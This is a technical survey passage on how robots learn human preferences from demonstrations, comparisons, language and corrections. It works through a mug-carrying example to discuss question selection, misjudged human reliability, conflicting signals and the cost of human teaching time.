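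INQUIRE's advantage over DemPref is difficult to interpret because the DemPref baseline spent three questions on demonstrations instead of one, and chose its comparisons by volume removal, an older rule that can favour uninformative pairs. A fairer test of letting the robot choose the kind of question would have compared INQUIRE with a robot that asks for one demonstration and then chooses comparisons by information gain. The simulated teacher also answered without error, and the robot used β = 20 for every kind of question. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest a separate β for each kind, because a mistaken critique can mean the opposite of what the person intended, while a mediocre demonstration is still roughly right.

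Callaghan (2023), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, found less benefit from letting the robot choose the type of question. The robot and the teacher each used one of three reward functions, which had only weights, weights plus a learned ideal value for each feature, or separate weights for low, middle and high values. On the pizza task with six features, robots that asked only for demonstrations did at least as well as those that chose freely in eight of the nine pairings of robot and teacher. When both used only weights, demonstrations alone and free choice each scored 0.999, compared with 0.665 for comparisons alone and 0.186 for critiques alone. The demonstrations came from an optimiser that knew the true reward, so these results probably overstate how well demonstrations work.

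The form of the reward also affected what the robot asked. The version that learned only weights mostly requested demonstrations, while the version that learned ideal values typically moved on to comparisons. Eleven people then taught both versions the pizza and spacecraft tasks, answering ten questions each time. The robots asked for a similar mix on the pizza task. On the spacecraft task, the version with only weights improved quickly, then got worse as the questions continued. The study didn't test a fixed order of questions, so it can't show whether choosing them flexibly helps real people.

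### The mug robot's next question

In the mug example, the robot has reached a belief of 0.75 in A (only the laptop matters), 0.01 in B (only the person matters) and 0.24 in C (both do). It most needs to know whether distance to the person matters, and it could just ask. The answer should be no under A and yes under B and C. If people answer correctly 90% of the time, the robot expects a yes with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. Its uncertainty about the answer is then 0.88 bits, of which 0.47 come from possible mistakes in answering, so the question yields 0.41 bits of information.

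| Question | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| "Does distance to the person matter?" | 0.41 |
| Repeat the comparison between the path past the person and the path past the laptop | 0.12 |
| Request a demonstration where all four combinations of near and far are possible | 0.06 |
| Request another demonstration in the original scene | 0 |

Both the comparison and the demonstrations use β = 2, as before. The comparison yields little information because someone with weights C picks each path half the time. Even if people with weights A or B never made a mistake, it would yield only 0.32 bits.

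The ranking depends on how accurately people answer the direct question:

| Correct answers | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 70% | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0.81 |

Below about 73%, the robot should repeat the comparison instead. Mistakes may also be more common in one direction. If people who care say yes 90% of the time, but half of those who don't care also say yes to be on the safe side, the question yields only 0.10 bits and the comparison is again slightly better.

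Suppose the robot asks a question only if it expects to gain more than 0.1 bits of information. It asks about the person's distance, and if the answer is no, its belief in A rises to 0.96. Repeating the comparison would then yield only 0.02 bits, and repeating the distance question only 0.08, so the robot stops. If the answer is yes, its belief in C rises to 0.72 and the comparison would yield 0.11 bits, just enough to justify asking it.

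But the most informative question can be a waste of time. If the mug must pass either the laptop or the person, the robot will carry it past the person whichever answer it gets. After a yes, the average weights are still 0.61 for the laptop and 0.39 for the person.

The answer becomes useful if the robot can also take a detour that avoids both, though the delay lowers its reward by 0.3. Before asking, the robot expects only 0.13 in extra reward from the detour for keeping clear of the person, so it wouldn't take it. After a yes, it expects 0.39 and would take the detour. A yes has probability 0.30, so the question raises the expected reward by 0.30 × (0.39 − 0.30) = 0.027 each time the robot makes this trip. Expected reward seems a better measure than bits for deciding whether a question justifies a person's time, because the total gain grows with how often the robot will use the answer.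 Calculating it requires a forecast of the scenes the robot will meet, and someone still has to decide how much reward a minute of the person's time is worth.

### How people take to different questions

In a study by Cakmak and Thomaz, people learning tasks from videos each asked about 41 questions in roughly 25 minutes, mostly about features. Besides asking whether a feature mattered, they asked whether it had to have a certain value (35% of feature questions), whether it could have a certain value (27%), and what values were allowed (10%). Only 4% of all questions were requests for a demonstration, and 81% were yes-or-no questions.

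Participants also pointed at objects or acted out what they meant in 62% of their questions. One lowered a block while asking whether it could be done without tilting. A robot could similarly hold the mug near the person while asking about that distance, which would help when a feature has no everyday name.

In a second experiment, people taught a humanoid robot that asked them three kinds of question. According to Georgia Tech, 72% of them thought questions about features were the smartest. The easiest questions to answer were those where the robot performed a motion and asked whether it was right. INQUIRE assigns its lowest cost to these questions, called critiques, so the result gives some support to that part of its cost scale.

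Cakmak and Thomaz report from their earlier work that people teaching a robot sometimes ignored questions they thought were bad and disliked a constant stream of them. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) compared robots that asked at every turn, only under certain conditions, or only when the teacher invited a question. Habibian and colleagues argue in *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) that informative questions can also seem arbitrary to the person answering. An information-gain rule doesn't account for these reactions unless the designer adds a penalty for them.

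### Letting a language model propose the question

All these methods choose from kinds of question that a designer has specified. A language model could suggest others, such as whether the bowl on the table is valuable. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) studies language models that ask users questions to infer their preferences, though not specifically for robots. In ASQ (2026), the language model only filters the features and doesn't choose the question.

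A robot could let a language model propose several questions and use information gain to choose among them. For each question, it would need to estimate how someone with weights A, B or C would answer, and how reliably.

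## What goes wrong when the signals conflict or the person is modelled wrongly?

A robot needs to know how reliably people answer a question to work out how useful it is to ask. It needs the same number, β, to interpret a demonstration or a remark. The mug example assumed values for β, and also assumed that the inputs are independent and consistent, that φ contains everything the person cares about, and that people choose by adding up reward. Adding another channel helps when some of these assumptions fail, but makes other failures worse.

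### Misjudged reliability

Suppose the mug has to pass either the laptop or the person, who cares only about the laptop (candidate A). They are clumsy with the arm, so the right β for their demonstrations is 0.5, compared with 2 for their comparisons. They fumble their one demonstration and take the mug past the laptop. Then they answer two comparisons, choosing the path past themselves both times. The robot's conclusion depends on the β it assumes for the demonstration:

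| Assumed β for the demonstration | Belief in A: laptop only | Belief in B: person only | Belief in C: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

At β = 6, one fumbled demonstration outweighs two correct answers. If the person had shown the right path, ignoring the demonstration would have made little difference, because with the correct β it would have raised the belief in A only from 0.75 to 0.79.

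Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry with simulated people, who gave demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops in a grid of coloured tiles where the reward had one weight per colour. A robot that assumed β = 1 learned poor rewards from people who were much noisier than that, but did almost as well as it could when people were more reliable than it assumed.

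The researchers explain that when a person makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also claim that if the person never makes a mistake, the true reward fits best whatever β the robot assumes. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim fails in the mug scene with four paths. Someone with weights A makes no mistake by avoiding both objects, but at β = 2 that path has a probability of 0.53 under C and only 0.44 under A. The simulations still support their advice to guess low when β is uncertain.

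A better remedy is to measure β. Ghosal and colleagues told people which reward to pursue, collected their inputs, and chose the β that made those inputs most probable. In simulation, 20 inputs were enough to estimate β to within about 0.05 on average, and the robot then learned almost as well as if it had known the true value.

Seven people also tried this in a game version of the grid. They steered with arrow keys at six steps a second, and the marker kept sliding if they pressed nothing, so demonstrations were hard. Comparisons had no time limit. Each person gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons. Using a measured β instead of 1 improved what the robot learned from demonstrations (p = .02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = .34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the robot chose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison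 (p = .0001). Each person did five trials, so these p-values are too low if the tests treated all 35 trials as independent.

A wrong β does extra harm when the robot chooses its own questions, because it also misjudges which ones are informative. In the simulations, demonstrations were most informative about reliable people and comparisons about unreliable ones, even when both types of feedback had the same β. A noisy demonstrator can show any of many uninformative motions, while a comparison limits them to two that the robot picked. DemPref's rule of starting with a demonstration may therefore be wrong for someone who struggles with the arm. Underestimating β isn't always safe here either. When comparisons had a true β of 10 and the robot assumed 1, it underestimated how informative they were and asked for the wrong kind of input.

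Each added channel brings another β to measure. Ghosal and colleagues did not test language, and their method requires people to act on preferences that aren't their own. A robot could ask someone to carry the mug as if only the laptop mattered, but they may be less careful than when protecting a laptop they actually care about.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Methods that multiply likelihoods, such as Baur and colleagues' method, assume that the inputs are independent once the reward is known. People often break this assumption when they explain themselves.

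In the earlier example, the person chose the path past themselves, which raised the belief in A to 0.59, and then said "watch the laptop", which raised it to 0.75. But they may only have been repeating why they made the choice. The correct rule for two inputs is:

P(choice, sentence | θ) = P(choice | θ) × P(sentence | choice, θ)

If everyone who picks that path then says "watch the laptop", the last factor is 1 under A, B and C, so the belief in A should stay at 0.59. If half of such remarks merely repeat the choice and the other half are independent, the belief should rise to 0.66. A robot that assumes independence also becomes more certain each time the person repeats the remark, and after hearing it four times, its belief in A would be 0.95.

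If someone chooses the path past the person over the path past the laptop, adding "because of the laptop" gives the robot no new information, because the chosen path has only that one advantage. A reason can be informative in other cases, such as the earlier choice between the wide and direct paths. The feature-query formula of Basu and colleagues misses this distinction because it uses the absolute difference in each feature, so it would count distance to the person as a possible reason for choosing the path that comes closer to the person. Allowing only features that favour the chosen motion would fix this case.

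Nobody seems to have measured how much harm double counting does in practice. Adding another type of input can only make the problem worse, particularly when the inputs share a mistake. For example, someone who isn't thinking about their own distance from the mug will neglect it in the demonstration, the comparison and the remark, and the robot will treat this as three independent signs that the distance doesn't matter.

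### When demonstration and language disagree

Suppose the person guides the mug wide of both objects but says that only the laptop matters. In the original scene, the demonstration and the statement are consistent, because the wide path is the only way to avoid the laptop. They conflict in the scene with all four combinations of near and far, where someone with weights A would bring the mug close to themselves half the time.

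*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have said it to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. Either way, the robot's model of at least one source is wrong. Multiplying the two sources' likelihoods is a poor way to combine them, because every candidate reward fits one of the sources badly and the result depends on details of models that are already wrong.

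The mug example shows how arbitrary the result can be. Suppose the remark has a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.05 under B and C, and β is 2 for demonstrations. After five demonstrations that avoid both objects, the robot's belief in A is 0.83. After twenty, its belief in C is 0.72. If the person swings wide out of habit, the extra fifteen demonstrations contain no information about their preferences, but they still shift the robot from favouring A to favouring C.

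The alternatives differ most clearly in a scene where the robot can carry the mug past the person or take a detour that avoids both objects and costs 0.3 in reward. The demonstrations suggest C, with weights (½, ½), and the remark suggests A, with weights (1, 0):

| Response to the conflict | Weights the robot uses | Takes the detour? | Reward lost if A is right | Reward lost if C is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
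| Average the two | (¾, ¼) | No | 0 | 0.2 |
| Trust the remark | (1, 0) | No | 0 | 0.2 |
| Trust the demonstrations | (½, ½) | Yes | 0.3 | 0 |
| Keep both, equally likely | (1, 0) or (½, ½) | No | 0 | 0.2 |
| Ask, and get a correct answer | The right ones | Only if C is right | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the weights and keeping both hypotheses lead to the same path here, but only a robot that keeps both can account for its uncertainty. It can calculate that a correct answer would be worth 0.1 in reward per trip, while a robot that has averaged the weights would calculate no gain from asking.

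Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare several ways of spreading a belief over conflicting rewards. One is a Gaussian centred on the average. With the spread they used, it would give a 36% probability that the person wants the mug close to them, which neither source suggested. Another lets each weight come from either source. In the mug example, this adds (1, ½) and (½, 0) to the two original lists of weights. It helps if each source is right about some features and wrong about others.

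Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) mixes the behaviour that two rewards produce instead of mixing their weights. It simulates a set of motions in which a random share follows one reward and the rest follow the other, then uses IRL to find a single reward that explains the mixture. With equal shares and β = 2, the mug scene gives weights of (0.71, 0.24), and other shares give other compromises. Following any of these rewards in the environment used to build it provably does no worse, on average, than following the worse of the two originals.

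The methods were tested in a small simulated kitchen, where the robot could turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then cake or toast, and couldn't undo any step. When one source favoured cake and the other toast, the sensible plan was to make dough and wait. MIRD and a variant of it were the least likely to let the stronger reward override the weaker one, but they occasionally did nothing.

In another test, both sources put a high value on cake or toast and a small value on pasta. If the sources are reliable, the robot should make dough, which can be used for cake or toast, but if both may be partly wrong, it should keep the flour in case the person wants only pasta. No method can do both, so a designer has to decide how far to trust sources that agree.

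Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test having the robot ask the person, although they consider this a main use for their methods. In the mug example, asking looks like the best remedy. The robot could say, "You kept the mug away from yourself as well. Does that matter to you?" It would learn less from a comparison. If the person chose the path past themselves over the detour, the robot's belief in A would rise only from 0.50 to 0.62, because the two paths are close in value under either candidate. A second channel creates conflicts, but it also reveals errors that the robot could not have noticed with only one.

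### Things the robot does not represent

No channel can raise the weight of a feature that isn't in φ, such as distance to the charging cable in the earlier example. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposes a warning sign. The robot estimates β together with θ instead of fixing β, and keeps the length of θ at 1 so that rescaling θ can't offset a change in β. If the most probable β is low for every candidate θ, none of them explains what the person did.

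In the scene with four paths, a cable that hangs in a different place each time might lead the person to take every path equally often. The best-fitting β is then 0 under A, B and C, and the robot can stop and ask for clarification. But if the cable always hangs near the laptop, the person may avoid the laptop in 88% of motions. Candidate A then fits perfectly with β = 2, so the robot gets no warning.

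Both cases occurred when twelve people guided a real arm carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When the task was to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, it had low confidence in every candidate set of weights. After the researchers changed the starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred from those paths that the laptop mattered.

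For a physical correction, the robot can estimate β from how much of the push was wasted:

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

Here u is the push the person gave, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of joints, and λ is the penalty on effort. For a push of size 5, β is about 16 times as high if a push of 4.9 would have been enough as it is if 3 would have been enough. Wasted effort suggests that the person was trying to change something other than the known features.

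Another twelve people used this method to correct a robot that held a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β led to significantly lower regret than a fixed β (p = .001), because the robot mostly ignored corrections that its features couldn't explain. When it had the feature, the two methods did equally well. Participants did not rate the robot as better at understanding them (p = .46), which makes sense, since ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it what the person wants.

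Ghosal and colleagues would attribute a low β to noise in the person's behaviour, and Merker and colleagues to a feature the person wasn't attending to. Measuring β on a known reward could help separate these explanations. If someone guides the arm reliably when told to avoid the laptop, but their β drops sharply when they follow their own preferences, a missing feature is more likely than a lack of skill. Language helps more than any other channel in this case, because the person can name the cable.

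### Teaching the robot a new feature

The robot still has to learn how to measure the missing feature. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) ask people for *feature traces*, which are movements along which one feature steadily decreases. To teach closeness to the cable, the person places the mug directly over it and guides the arm away until they are comfortable with the distance. They don't have to give any numbers. Every state in the trace should score higher than all later ones, so a trace with 20 states provides 190 ordered pairs for training a neural network. Once the network can measure the feature, the robot learns the feature's weight from demonstrations or corrections as usual.

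Learning a feature from traces works best when the traces cover different directions and heights, which is easy for distance from an object but harder for something like slowing down near objects. When the robot was missing one feature, learning it from traces produced rewards that generalised better than those from a neural network trained on the raw state. When people taught every feature from scratch, the method still did better most of the time, but the results were less clear when the teachers were novices. The novices used a simulated arm because the study took place during the pandemic, and guiding a real arm might have given better traces.

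Feature traces are extra work that doesn't directly get the mug carried. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, avoid this by using what people do anyway while customising a robot. They had 25 people choose videos, sounds and head movements for a small wheeled robot that finds lost items. The participants browsed up to a hundred options at a time and tried some of them on the robot. A neural network Φ then learned to place options from the same group, tried or ignored, closer together than options from different groups:

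L = max(|Φ(a) − Φ(b)|² − |Φ(a) − Φ(c)|² + m, 0)

Options a and b come from one group, c comes from the other, and m is the margin by which c should be farther away.

Participants tried 73 options each on average and took about 9 seconds per option, compared with 27 seconds per answer when they picked a favourite from three. With 42 new people, the learned features captured preferences better and with fewer interactions than features learned from the robot's behaviour alone.

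It isn't clear how well this would work for a robot arm, which would need a library of motions that people enjoy browsing. The method also counts an option as ignored even if the person never scrolled down to it. It learns what earlier users cared about, so it would probably miss one owner's concern for an heirloom bowl. Feature traces could capture that concern, provided the robot or its owner notices the feature is missing.

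### People who don't add up reward

All these methods assume that people judge a motion by its total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead judge by regret. Regret is the reward a motion gives up compared with the best possible behaviour from the same starting point, including later reward lost because the motion ends in a worse position.

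Suppose each step away from the laptop earns a reward of 1. In the first clip, the mug starts above the laptop and leaves as fast as it can, spending two of its four steps at a safe distance. In the second, it starts in the open and carelessly drifts over the laptop for one of its four steps. Both clips end at the same safe spot. With β = 2, a person who judges by total reward (2 versus 3) prefers the second clip 88% of the time, while a person who judges by regret (0 versus 1) prefers the first clip 88% of the time. A robot that assumes the wrong model would learn the opposite of what the person meant. The two models agree when both clips have the same start and the same end, so a designer can avoid the problem by comparing only such clips.

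Baur and colleagues use both ideas in one system: total reward for comparisons, and a form of regret for emergency stops.

People's demonstrations don't always maximise a summed reward. In the 2020 study by Bobu and colleagues, the feature for height was the cup's distance to the table, added up over the whole motion. The best demonstration would lower the cup to the table at once and slide it along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, which the robot treated as noise. A single demonstration left the weights uncertain, but all twelve together pointed to the right ones.

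Ghosal and colleagues tested whether adjusting β can absorb such departures from the model. They simulated people who undervalue later rewards, people who focus on the most intense moment of a motion, and people who think good outcomes are likelier than they are. For people with the first two biases at once, the regret, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than random behaviour, was:

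| What the robot assumes | Regret |
|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.37 |
| β measured on known rewards | 0.11 |
| The exact biases | 0.05 |

Measuring β did not help with over-optimistic people. Their best-fitting β varied from one reward to another, and when the bias was extreme, every candidate reward explained their behaviour about equally badly. Comparisons could help here, because a demonstrator has to predict what the robot will do next, while someone comparing two finished motions doesn't. False expectations should therefore distort only the demonstration, although a tendency to undervalue later rewards would affect both.

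### Teachers, and people who change their minds

The Boltzmann model also assumes that a demonstrator is just doing the task, when they may be trying to teach. In the scene with four paths, someone with weights A who is just carrying the mug will often avoid both objects by chance. Someone who wants to teach A would bring the mug close to themselves to show that this distance doesn't matter, and would avoid both objects only if they wanted to teach C.

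After one demonstration that avoids both, a robot that assumes ordinary behaviour raises its belief in C only from 0.33 to 0.38, while one that assumes a perfect teacher becomes certain of C. If the person was just carrying the mug, that certainty is unjustified, because someone with weights A takes this path 44% of the time. Assuming ordinary behaviour is safer, though the robot then learns less from a good teacher. The robot could also ask for one kind of demonstration, by saying "Carry it as you normally would" or "Show me what matters".

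People may also form or change their preferences during the session. Dennler and colleagues describe customising a robot as a search in which people don't know their exact goal beforehand because they are still learning what the robot can do.

Suppose someone picks the path past themselves three times, sees how close the hot coffee comes, and then picks the path past the laptop three times. Their weights have changed from A to B. If the robot multiplies all six likelihoods, it gives C a probability of 0.87, although this person never cared about both objects equally. If it instead halves the influence of earlier answers each time a new one arrives, it gives B 0.64 and C 0.33. But this also discounts good evidence, so if someone kept weights A throughout, the probability the robot gives A would stay below 0.75 however many times they gave the same answer.

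Using more channels makes the session longer, which gives preferences more time to shift. If a person gives a demonstration, changes their mind and then makes a remark, the robot may mistake the change for a conflict between the two sources. Unlike the other channels, language lets the person state the change directly. If they say "I've changed my mind about the laptop", the robot can discard what it had inferred about that feature and keep the rest.

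## How much human effort do the extra channels save?

An extra channel saves effort only if it replaces more of the person's work than it adds. Researchers report a gain for each of the methods below, but they measure it in different ways:

| Method | Unit | Headline gain | Baseline | Users | People behind the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DemPref | Comparisons answered | One demonstration and 10 comparisons match 20 to 35 comparisons | Comparisons alone, chosen by volume removal | Simulated | 0 |
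| Masked IRL | Demonstrations per preference | Up to 4.7 times fewer | The same network without masks | Simulated | 0 |
| Comparative language | Time per query; survey score | 11.3% less time; 23.9% higher score | Randomly chosen pairwise comparisons | Real | 10 |
| ReCouPLe | Pairs of motions ranked correctly | Up to 1.5 times as many | Choices without reasons | Simulated | 0 |
| Freeform Preference Learning | Successful attempts | 38 percentage points more | Imitation of demonstrations and successful attempts | Real | Not stated |
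| ASQ | Change in normalised reward | +0.021, against −0.018 | Further demonstrations without an explanation | Real | 12 |
| INQUIRE | Accuracy of the learned reward over 20 questions | Best average over four problems | DemPref, and robots that ask one kind of question | Simulated | 0 |

Only the first three rows measure human effort, either as actions or as time. The other four measure how well the robot learned. To convert those results into effort saved, we would need to know how much more teaching the baseline needed to perform as well.

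The size of a gain also depends on the baseline. A network without a mask needed about 4.7 times as much data as Masked IRL, but Hwang and colleagues report that a network with the masked inputs deleted needed at most 33% more data than Masked IRL. Most of the saving therefore comes from having a mask at all.

Gains from different papers can't simply be added or multiplied. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* credits information gain with a tenfold improvement in data efficiency over earlier rules such as volume removal. The DemPref experiments used volume removal. If the tenfold improvement applied there too, the 25 comparisons that a demonstration saved in the spacecraft task would shrink to two or three.

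Even within one experiment, two measures of learning can give conflicting results. Hirota and colleagues tracked how well the learned reward predicted a simulated user's choices in general and how good its top-ranked motion was. When the robot learned from pairwise comparisons, its predictions kept improving while its top-ranked motion got worse. Whether ten more comparisons were worth the effort therefore depends on which measure is used.

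Bıyık describes comparative language as almost twice as fast as pairwise comparisons in wall-clock time, but a user study he co-authored found that it took only 11.3% less time per query. Both figures could be right if comparative language also needed about 44% fewer queries. The study can't confirm this, because every participant answered 20 queries of each kind.

### Turning comparisons into minutes

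Suppose an extra channel saves 20 comparisons. In the DemPref user study, the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question. If the person then watches two 15-second motions and takes 5 seconds to answer, one comparison takes 80 seconds.

The 45-second wait comes from the software, and Bıyık and colleagues later avoided most of it. They generated 500,000 random questions and calculated the features of every motion in advance, so the robot only had to search a list. If that search takes one second, a comparison takes 36 seconds.

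People in the ASQ study took about 15 to 17 seconds to guide the arm through each demonstration, so 16 seconds is a reasonable figure for the motion itself. Someone also has to either return the arm and the mug to their starting places, which might take 44 seconds, or move the objects to create a new scene, which might take two minutes.

| | Robot generates each question (45 s) | Questions prepared in advance (1 s) |
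|---|---|---|
| Time for 20 comparisons | 26 min 40 s | 12 min |
| Demonstrations in that time, counting only the motion | 100 | 45 |
| With 44 seconds to reset the arm and mug | 26 | 12 |
| With two minutes to rearrange the scene | 11 | 5 |

Setting up the scene takes longer than demonstrating the motion, but the 11 demonstrations in rearranged scenes may still teach the robot more than 26 in the same scene.

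By this estimate, the first demonstration takes about a minute, including the reset, and saves 10 to 25 comparisons, or 13 to 33 minutes. If the comparison questions are prepared in advance, it still saves 6 to 15 minutes, though five minutes of practice with the arm would use up much of this smaller saving.

By contrast, replacing further demonstrations with comparisons probably doesn't save time. In their user study, Palan and colleagues replaced four of five demonstrations with 15 comparisons, having matched the two methods on a simulated user. At one minute per demonstration and 80 seconds per comparison, the four demonstrations would take 4 minutes and the 15 comparisons 20. Demonstrations by keyboard may well have taken longer than guiding the arm by hand, but each would have had to take five minutes for the two methods to take equally long.

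The researchers put the total human time for training the arm at about 30 minutes, which fits this estimate if the remaining 10 minutes went on instructions, practice and the demonstration. DemPref gave people a robot they liked better, but it probably didn't save them time compared with giving five demonstrations.

Guiding a seven-joint arm for a minute also takes more effort than waiting for a minute. Someone who doesn't have to watch the robot can read their email while it prepares a question. Total time is easier to compare across studies than effort, but it leaves out how tiring or annoying the work is.

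### When the same people try different channels

The comparative language study is the most direct test of language against comparisons, because the same ten people used both. They judged language more time-efficient and comparisons more convenient. Eight were satisfied with how well the robot adapted to language, and three with how well it adapted to comparisons. But they had more practice with language, having just taken part in another study where they corrected the robot's motions with remarks. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the results. The time per query also varied more with language, since some people typed long sentences.

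There is less evidence on whether demonstrations take more effort than comparisons. Taken at face value, the workload ratings from the two ASQ studies suggest that ten comparisons without an explanation (about 25 out of 100) were about as much work as three demonstrations (25 to 28). However, the two groups were different people, and one group guided a real arm while the other watched simulated motions.

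In the DemPref study, each participant tried a method with comparisons and one without, and participants didn't find the one with comparisons significantly easier. Bıyık warns that a robot may need so many answers that teaching it becomes impractical, even if each answer is easy to give.

Torne and colleagues provide the best evidence on how to spend a fixed amount of time, because they compared Freeform Preference Learning (FPL) with overall choices in two ways. In the toast task, people made about 1,477 judgements on separate axes across 295 pairs of videos, or five per pair. One baseline received overall choices for the same number of pairs, and the other received nearly the same number of labels. If each judgement took 1/1.85 of the time of an overall choice, as the researchers measured on average, the costs compare as follows:

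| Toast task | Labels | Annotation time (one overall choice = 1) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall choices, same number of pairs | 295 | 295 | 0% |
| FPL | 1,477 | about 800 | 70% |
| Overall choices, similar number of labels | 1,492 | 1,492 | 10% |

FPL took about 2.7 times as long as the first baseline and roughly half as long as the second. Judging each axis therefore adds work to every pair of videos, but here it was a much better use of time than watching more pairs.

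In the shorts task, the researchers gave the baseline more annotation time than FPL, so the comparison doesn't depend on how one counts labels. FPL succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts and the baseline in 6. That is encouraging, but with so few attempts the difference could be due to chance.

None of these studies had the same people teach one task with demonstrations, comparisons and language separately. There may be no single ranking of the three. Callaghan expects the best kind of question to depend on what the robot already knows, the state it is in when it asks, and how much effort the answer takes in that task.

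### Work that happens before the session

Headline figures usually start counting when the user starts teaching. By then, other people may have done most of the work.

The 1,200 expert demonstrations for the real-robot version of Masked IRL would take 20 hours at one minute each, including the reset. The trained network could then follow instructions for new preferences without further demonstrations, so a new user had almost nothing to do. Producing the masks with a language model takes little human time, but someone has to check their quality.

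For FPL, the annotation time in the table above is only part of the human effort. Torne and colleagues also started from 386 demonstrations across three of their four real tasks. The robot made 928 attempts at the four tasks for people to compare on video, and a person would normally have to put the toast, plates and shorts back between attempts.

Whether this preparation pays off depends on how many people benefit from it:

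total time per user = preparation time / number of users + time with each user

If a comparison takes 35 seconds to watch and answer, the 11.3% saving in the comparative language study comes to 4 seconds per query, or 79 seconds over 20 queries. The method first needed 321 trajectories for pretraining. If each took a minute to record, language would have to save 79 seconds for each of about 240 people to make up for the recording time alone. Fewer people would be needed if language also reduced the number of queries, as people's higher ratings of the robot suggest it might.

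The work of designing features by hand is harder to measure in minutes. DemPref, ASQ and the pretraining for comparative language all depend on such features, and ASQ also needs a simulator to generate its reference demonstrations. A laboratory that already has a simulator and a list of features will need much less effort to use these methods than one that starts from nothing.

An engineer may be happy to spend a month on preparation if it saves thousands of customers ten minutes each, but for a single robot in one home, it makes more sense to ask the owner a few more questions.

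### Simulated users who answer as the robot expects

Four of the seven headline figures come from simulated users. Simulated users are useful because their true reward is known, they don't get tired, and a researcher can repeat an experiment many times. But they often follow the same formula that the robot uses to interpret them. In the DemPref experiments, a simulated user chose between two motions with the Bradley-Terry probabilities that the robot assumed.

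Suppose the mug robot has narrowed the candidates to A (only the laptop matters) and B (only the person matters), which are equally likely. It asks for a choice between the path past the person and the path past the laptop, and repeats the question until one path has been chosen two more times than the other. With β = 2, the leading candidate then has a probability of 98%.

| Someone with weights A | Chooses correctly | Questions needed on average | Robot settles on B |
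|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user, as the robot assumes | 88% | 2.5 | 2% |
| Real person who is less reliable | 70% | 3.4 | 16% |

With the real person, the robot asks about one more question than with the simulated user and is wrong almost nine times as often, although it is just as confident. Researchers who tested it only with the simulated user would measure 2.5 questions and an error rate of 2%, and would see no sign in their results that it does worse with a real person.

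This example still assumes that mistakes are random. People can also err in the same direction every time, and then repeating the question doesn't help. Bıyık and colleagues cite work by Kwon and colleagues (2020), who found that people facing risk were consistently too cautious or too daring, depending on what they stood to gain or lose. A person with such a bias would reinforce a wrong belief that a simulated user with random errors would eventually correct.

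Simulated users make the baseline look better too, so some of the distortion cancels out when both methods rely on the same kind of answer, but not when they use different channels. In the DemPref simulations, the answers to comparisons contained random errors, but the demonstrations, which an optimiser produced, did not. That made a demonstration look more valuable relative to a comparison than it would be from a person who struggles to demonstrate with a keyboard. The researchers also used a single hand-tuned reward for each of the three tasks, so the variation across the eight runs per condition reflects chance rather than differences between people.

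The link can be less direct, as with comparative language, where the simulated user and the robot used different formulas to decide which remark was likely. But the simulated user's reward consisted of the same hand-made features that the researchers had used to write the pretraining sentences, and the user's remarks came from those sentences, so it could never ask for something the pretraining hadn't covered.

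Changing the formula is one way to make such tests harder. Bıyık describes the Thurstonian model, in which each option's reward receives its own random error, and models from behavioural economics that include people's biases. The Thurstonian model would be an easy test for a robot that assumes Bradley-Terry, because the two models predict similar choices. A simulated user who ignores a feature, favours the video on the left, or changes their mind halfway through would be a harder test.

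### A fair test of teaching time

To find out whether extra channels save time, researchers would have to let untrained people teach a real robot arm their own preferences. They could test demonstrations alone, demonstrations with comparisons, demonstrations with language, and all three together. Each participant would try every method, each on a different but similar task, and the order would vary between participants because people get better at teaching and clearer about what they want as they go.

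Timing should start with the instructions and include practice, waiting, resetting the scene, and repairing misunderstandings. Every few minutes, the robot would plan motions for scenes it hadn't seen during teaching, such as one where the mug must pass either the laptop or the person. Teaching would continue, and the participant would judge these motions later without knowing which method had produced them. The researchers could then measure how long each method took to produce motions that the participant accepted in, say, four out of five new scenes. They should also report any participants who never reached that threshold, because leaving them out would make a difficult method look faster than it is.

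Asking people to judge the motions again a week later would show whether the robot had learned a lasting preference or a passing one. A workload questionnaire would help distinguish sessions that take the same time but differ in how tiring they are.

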